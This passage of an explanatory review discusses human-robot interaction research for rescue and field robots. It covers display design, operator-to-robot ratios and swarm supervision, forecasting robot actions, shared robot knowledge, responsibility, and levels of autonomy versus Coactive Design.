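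A full 3-D picture seems to work best when combined with a close-up. Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation*, tested 31 people on ordinary video, stereo video, a point cloud (a 3-D scene made of measured dots), and a point cloud combined with video from a camera on the robot's wrist. The combination did best because the point cloud showed the overall layout and the wrist camera supplied detail where the dots were inaccurate. The study concerned handling objects, so it's unclear how much of the benefit carries over to driving.

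A headset alone does not guarantee success. In *GHOST in the Robots* (2026), three of the authors tried nine tasks that required two robots, such as passing a toy from one to the other. All three completed eight tasks using a headset with a 3-D scene, but only five using the same headset with plain video. With an ordinary tablet, all three completed six, but there were two tasks that none of them could complete. The evidence is weak because the only participants were three experts testing their own system, but it suggests that the 3-D scene made the headset more reliable.

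Wider and additional views have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues report that a wide view makes the robot seem to move faster and can increase mental workload and motion sickness. With stereo video, people hit fewer obstacles in one driving study, but crane operators in another study did no better. In Mutzenich's (2022) experiments on operating vehicles remotely, people understood the situation less well when they also had a rear-view feed. They responded faster and more accurately to 360-degree video in a headset than on a screen.

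The way an operator controls the view can affect how long a task takes, even when the cameras stay the same. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation*, Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) had 17 people wear a headset, guide a four-legged robot through a foam-walled maze and photograph symbols on the walls. Participants drove the robot with a joystick or by walking on a treadmill. Joystick drivers took about 178 seconds when the camera followed their head movements and 258 seconds when they aimed it by hand.

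Some of that difference may come from an awkward controller, because joystick drivers who aimed the camera by hand had to press a button to switch between driving and looking. Treadmill users didn't have to switch, but head control still cut the time from 282 to 214 seconds. Participants photographed nearly all the targets under every condition, so the main gain was in speed and effort.

Head control may not help people judge distances. Butler describes a 2004 experiment by Dash in which people judged distances equally well whether they moved the camera with their head, a joystick or a keyboard, though Dash thought limitations of the equipment might have hidden a difference. Head control probably helped in the maze because it made it easier to look around while driving.

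Machine vision could do some of the interpreting as well as the measuring. Priyadarshan and colleagues propose adding a vision-language model so that an operator could ask the robot what is in view. That might help operators notice things like the remains that tired rescuers overlooked in New York, but none of these display studies tested it. If the answer is wrong, the operator may have only the same narrow picture to check it against.

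The newer driving studies also took place indoors on prepared courses. Priyadarshan and colleagues expect their laser map and vibration to keep working when smoke blocks the cameras' view, but they tested both in a well-lit room, and thick smoke also scatters laser light.

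## Designing for the people who run robots and rely on them

Most of the displays in those experiments helped the person driving the robot. In a rescue, someone else usually has to act on what the robot finds. Woods and colleagues ask designers to support both the driver (the "robotic handler") and the person who has to act (the "problem holder"). A search at the World Trade Center shows how different their jobs can be.

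On the evening of 18 September 2001, Virginia Task Force 2 asked for robots to look inside a hollow steel beam in the rubble of Tower 2. By Murphy's timeline, two operators searched with two Inuktun robots for about six and a half minutes until one robot failed, then for about as long again until the other did. The robot crew fetched a spare from the convention centre and used its parts to repair both. The handlers did all of this work, while the task force had to decide whether the beam was worth searching, whether a shape on the screen was a person and what to do about it. Rescuers recognised a torso in this beam but missed a head and a hand.

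A handler needs to know about the robot, such as whether its tracks are gripping, how much tether is out and what it is about to hit. A problem holder needs to know about the place, including where in the pile the picture comes from and how much of the void nobody has seen yet. Problem holders also need time to study the picture, but a live driving view changes as soon as the handler steers away, even if someone is still trying to identify a grey shape. Nielsen and colleagues' combined display, for instance, helped people drive more than it helped them search a real building. Murphy recommends that control units record and replay video so that commanders and the crews who free victims can study it.

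The person running a robot and the person relying on it may even disagree about whether a run succeeded. At a disaster site, one robot went from street level down into a boiler room, and its tether tangled in steel reinforcing bars on the way back up. The handler had lost control of the robot, but the robot had uncovered a promising void, so rescuers shored it up, went in and collected the robot on the way.

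There can also be several problem holders. In a 2025 interview with *Uncrewed Systems Technology*, Robin Murphy says that construction engineers, as well as the operator, need the robot's sensor feeds because they have to plan how to free a survivor, which takes ten hours on average. A sudden release of pressure can kill the survivor unless someone gives the right drugs at the right time.

### How many people a robot needs

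Murphy argues that a rescue robot needs at least two people. Her reasons, according to *Teams*, an online survey of research on human-robot interaction, are the demands of the task, the form of the robot and the need to protect its operators. The Inuktuns needed someone to manage the tether, and Murphy expects every rescue robot to need at least a safety rope. The survey finds strong support for her view in field trials with mature robots, but only partial support in competitions with more ambitious, less mature ones.

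The second person can help the operator understand the scene as well as handle the rope. In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (2004), Burke, Murphy and colleagues report on 28 robot operators in search exercises. Operators who talked more with their teammates about the task were rated higher on situation awareness and found the victim more often. However, the researchers didn't assign operators to talk more or less, so operators who understood the scene better may have talked more because they had more to say.

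The opposing case is that a robot with enough autonomy leaves its operator free most of the time to manage other robots. Researchers call the largest number of similar, independent robots one person can manage the "fan-out". A common estimate divides the time a robot can work unattended by the time the operator spends on each visit, and adds one. If a robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage 120/30 + 1, or five robots. If that person also has to study the pictures, and each visit grows to 60 seconds, the number drops to three. The estimate assumes that robots never need help at the same moment and that switching between them takes no time. *Teams* treats fan-out only as a guideline for designers.

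Field exercises have gone far beyond five robots per person. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied trained commanders who each directed a swarm of mixed vehicles at military training sites. Oregon State University explains that the commanders picked a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, like a quarterback, instead of driving the vehicles, and that they reported their workload every ten minutes. The final exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions.

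*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm system built for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its developers tested it at five urban training ranges over four years, and in one exercise they examined whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. A ratio like that counts only the person giving commands, but a fair count of handlers would also include anyone who repairs the vehicles or changes their batteries.

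DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest to find objects in tunnels and caves, allowed each team a single human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need very little human input. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until changes to the interface reduced it.

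Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) provide the most useful comparison, in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They ran 16 outdoor missions modelled on the contest, ten hours in all, some with an operator and some with the robots alone. Teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents. The two arrangements scored about the same in routine conditions, so the operator seems to have mattered most in unusual ones. Several of the researchers came from the organisation that built the robots, so a result that doesn't favour the robots' autonomy is a little more convincing.

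Operators spent 70% of mission time in a mode called directed autonomy, in which the robots divide the work among themselves and the operator marks areas to search first. In this mode, operators acted largely as problem holders, but they became handlers again when a robot had to get through a space where it was likely to make mistakes.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a standard ratio. In *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*, Moran (2025) reports a Coventry University simulation in which experienced drivers watched three to nine self-driving cars. They did best with about five and considerably worse with nine. With only three, some intervened too often. Their only task was to decide whether a standby driver should step in, so the design still depended on a second person.

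Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. They asked 34 people to watch seven-second clips of simulated drones and name the colour of one that vanished. When the swarm shrank slightly between clips, people tended to rate their workload higher than when it had stayed at the smaller size. When the swarm grew slightly, they tended to rate their workload the same or lower. These differences disappeared after large changes. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would produce larger differences, and explain the result as a mental reset. Their evidence is patterns in plotted averages, so the effect needs a firmer test.

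Murphy's minimum of two people seems well supported for a tethered robot in rubble, but not as a rule for robots in general. The swarm exercises took place at prepared sites, and the commanders used plays they had learned beforehand. *Teams* also describes an intermediate position that fits this evidence better, which is to work out how many people it takes to run a given set of robots well and let them hand robots to one another as the work changes.

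### Seeing what the robot will do next

Robinson and colleagues' robots could stop exploring to carry data back towards the base, turn round when their batteries ran low, or take over a passage that another robot had left unfinished. Each of these behaviours is sensible, but an operator who sees a robot turn back at the mouth of a chamber can't tell from the movement alone whether it is low on power, delivering data or stuck, so a coordination surprise can arise without any malfunction. Operators reported more trust in the robots after watching them work, but did not always find their behaviour understandable, even after successful missions.

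Woods and colleagues propose "better tools to see into future robotic activities and contingencies". Future activities are what the robot will do if nothing changes, such as the route it will take and where it will stop. Contingencies are events that would change its plan, such as a weak radio signal or a blocked passage. A display might draw the robot's route into the chamber and show that it will have to turn back in four minutes to save its battery. The handler could then get a second robot ready, and the problem holder could send the first one straight to the far wall if that was the part that mattered.

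Stubbs and colleagues' test of a software stand-in is some evidence that such tools help, but the tools also take up people's attention. People in the Coventry study said that clear and timely information helped them decide, but too many messages distracted them.

A forecast can include only the contingencies that the robot's software represents. If the robot mistakes a pool of water for a floor, the display will show a route across the water. The forecast is still useful because a person who sees that route can object before the robot moves. A list of the robot's recent actions would show the mistake only after the robot had moved.

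### Robots that share a model

Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), tried to improve coordination by changing the robots. At Tufts University, they put each participant in a virtual spacecraft with two simulated robots. Every minute, a rover on Mars announced the position of a landmark, which the participant had to mark on a map. Meanwhile, tubes in three wings of the ship kept breaking. A robot could repair a broken tube only after the participant had found it and switched it off.

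In one group, the two robots shared a knowledge base covering the state of the tubes and each robot's location, abilities and current action. In the other, each robot had its own knowledge base, and the robots could not communicate with each other. Participants could tell one robot what the other was doing, but most didn't. In both groups, the robots followed the same rules and announced each action aloud when they began and finished it.

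The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed 26, with 13 in each group.

| Average result | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Score (time lasted × map accuracy) | 5.60 | 9.51 |
| Time lasted | 516 s | 689 s |
| Map accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Workload and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly, perhaps because people put the effort they saved into the map. Robots without shared knowledge more often ended up in the same wing, and each move to another wing took about 30 seconds.

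The sample is small, and Gervits and colleagues excluded eight people for lasting too short a time or getting nothing right on the map. Both measures count toward the score, and the researchers do not report how many of the eight came from each group. The baseline is also easy to beat, because few designers would leave two robots on one ship with no link between them.

The experiment weakens a broad claim that machines coordinate poorly. Two robots that read from the same memory can agree on the state of the world more closely than two people can. But Woods and colleagues were writing about robots working with people, and the robots' shared model contained nothing about what the human knew or wanted, which Gervits and colleagues left for later work. In both groups, a robot correctly interpreted and could carry out only half of the instructions people gave. Current language models would probably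 misunderstand fewer of them, but the robots would still have no way to track what their human partner had noticed.

The group without shared knowledge also supports the older argument that coordination takes time and effort. Those robots could have behaved as well as the others if people had kept them informed, but the people were busy with a map and did not have time.

### Who answers for the robot

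The last issue Woods and colleagues list is responsibility in human-robot teams. The underlying idea, which Woods had set out in 2002 in a group of "Laws of Responsibility", is that people create, operate and modify machines for human purposes, however autonomous those machines may be in some conditions. On this view, people remain responsible when a robot is autonomous, but its autonomy changes how they carry out that responsibility.

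IJtsma and Hargis separate three things that designers can assign for each function: competency (who is able to do it), authority (who may do it) and responsibility (who is accountable for the outcome). Suppose a robot can choose its own route and is allowed to, while the task force leader is accountable for the search. If the robot skips a side passage and no display shows it, the leader is accountable for a decision they could neither see nor change. People may instead blame the handler, simply because the handler held the controls. A designer can reduce this mismatch between responsibility and control by showing the leader which areas remain unsearched and giving them a way to send the robot back.

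In 2009 Murphy and Woods turned the idea into three rules meant to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Under these rules, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The robot must respond to people as their roles require. It must also have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can pass control smoothly to others.

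### Levels of autonomy and Coactive Design

Engineers have often divided work between people and machines by choosing how much of the job to automate. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of autonomy in 1978. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone.

Coactive Design, developed by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, begins with how people and machines depend on each other. For each part of a job, the designer asks who could do it, who could help, and what each would have to see, predict or direct for the help to work. This dependence can be unavoidable, as when a robot cannot repair a tube until a person switches the tube off, or optional, as when a person could warn a capable robot about mud on the stairs.

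Robinson and colleagues' object detector shows that a level of autonomy can fail to capture the operator's workload. The robots flagged possible objects and the operator approved each report before submitting it, an arrangement that is easy to place on a scale of autonomy. But the detector had to accept many false alarms to avoid missing real objects, and several robots sending all their candidates at once would have overwhelmed the operator. The team made the job manageable by having the robots track each detection in space and send far fewer reports, without changing who approved what.

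Critics also object that rating a whole robot with one number hides large differences between its functions, since a robot may map a tunnel unaided but need help on a staircase. IJtsma and Hargis cite the complaint that such classifications oversimplify how people and machines interact.

Part of this criticism applies to how people have used the scale. Sheridan and Verplank's original version broke a decision into steps, such as who proposes the options, who selects one and what the computer reports to the person afterwards, but many later writers copied only the short list. Levels also make measurement possible. Robinson and colleagues could report that operators spent 70% of their time in directed autonomy only because the system had named modes, from teleoperation to full autonomy. Johnson and colleagues could show the downsides of autonomy in the blocks game only by raising it in steps.

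IJtsma and Hargis, who offer a rival method, note that Coactive Design does not represent coordination as work in its own right and becomes unwieldy with many people and machines. It also takes more work from the designer, who has to go through the job piece by piece and guess where help will matter. For a robot with one handler and one narrow task, a level of autonomy may be enough to start with. But once a task force, an engineer and a medic all depend on the same camera, the level is little help in deciding what to show on each of their screens.
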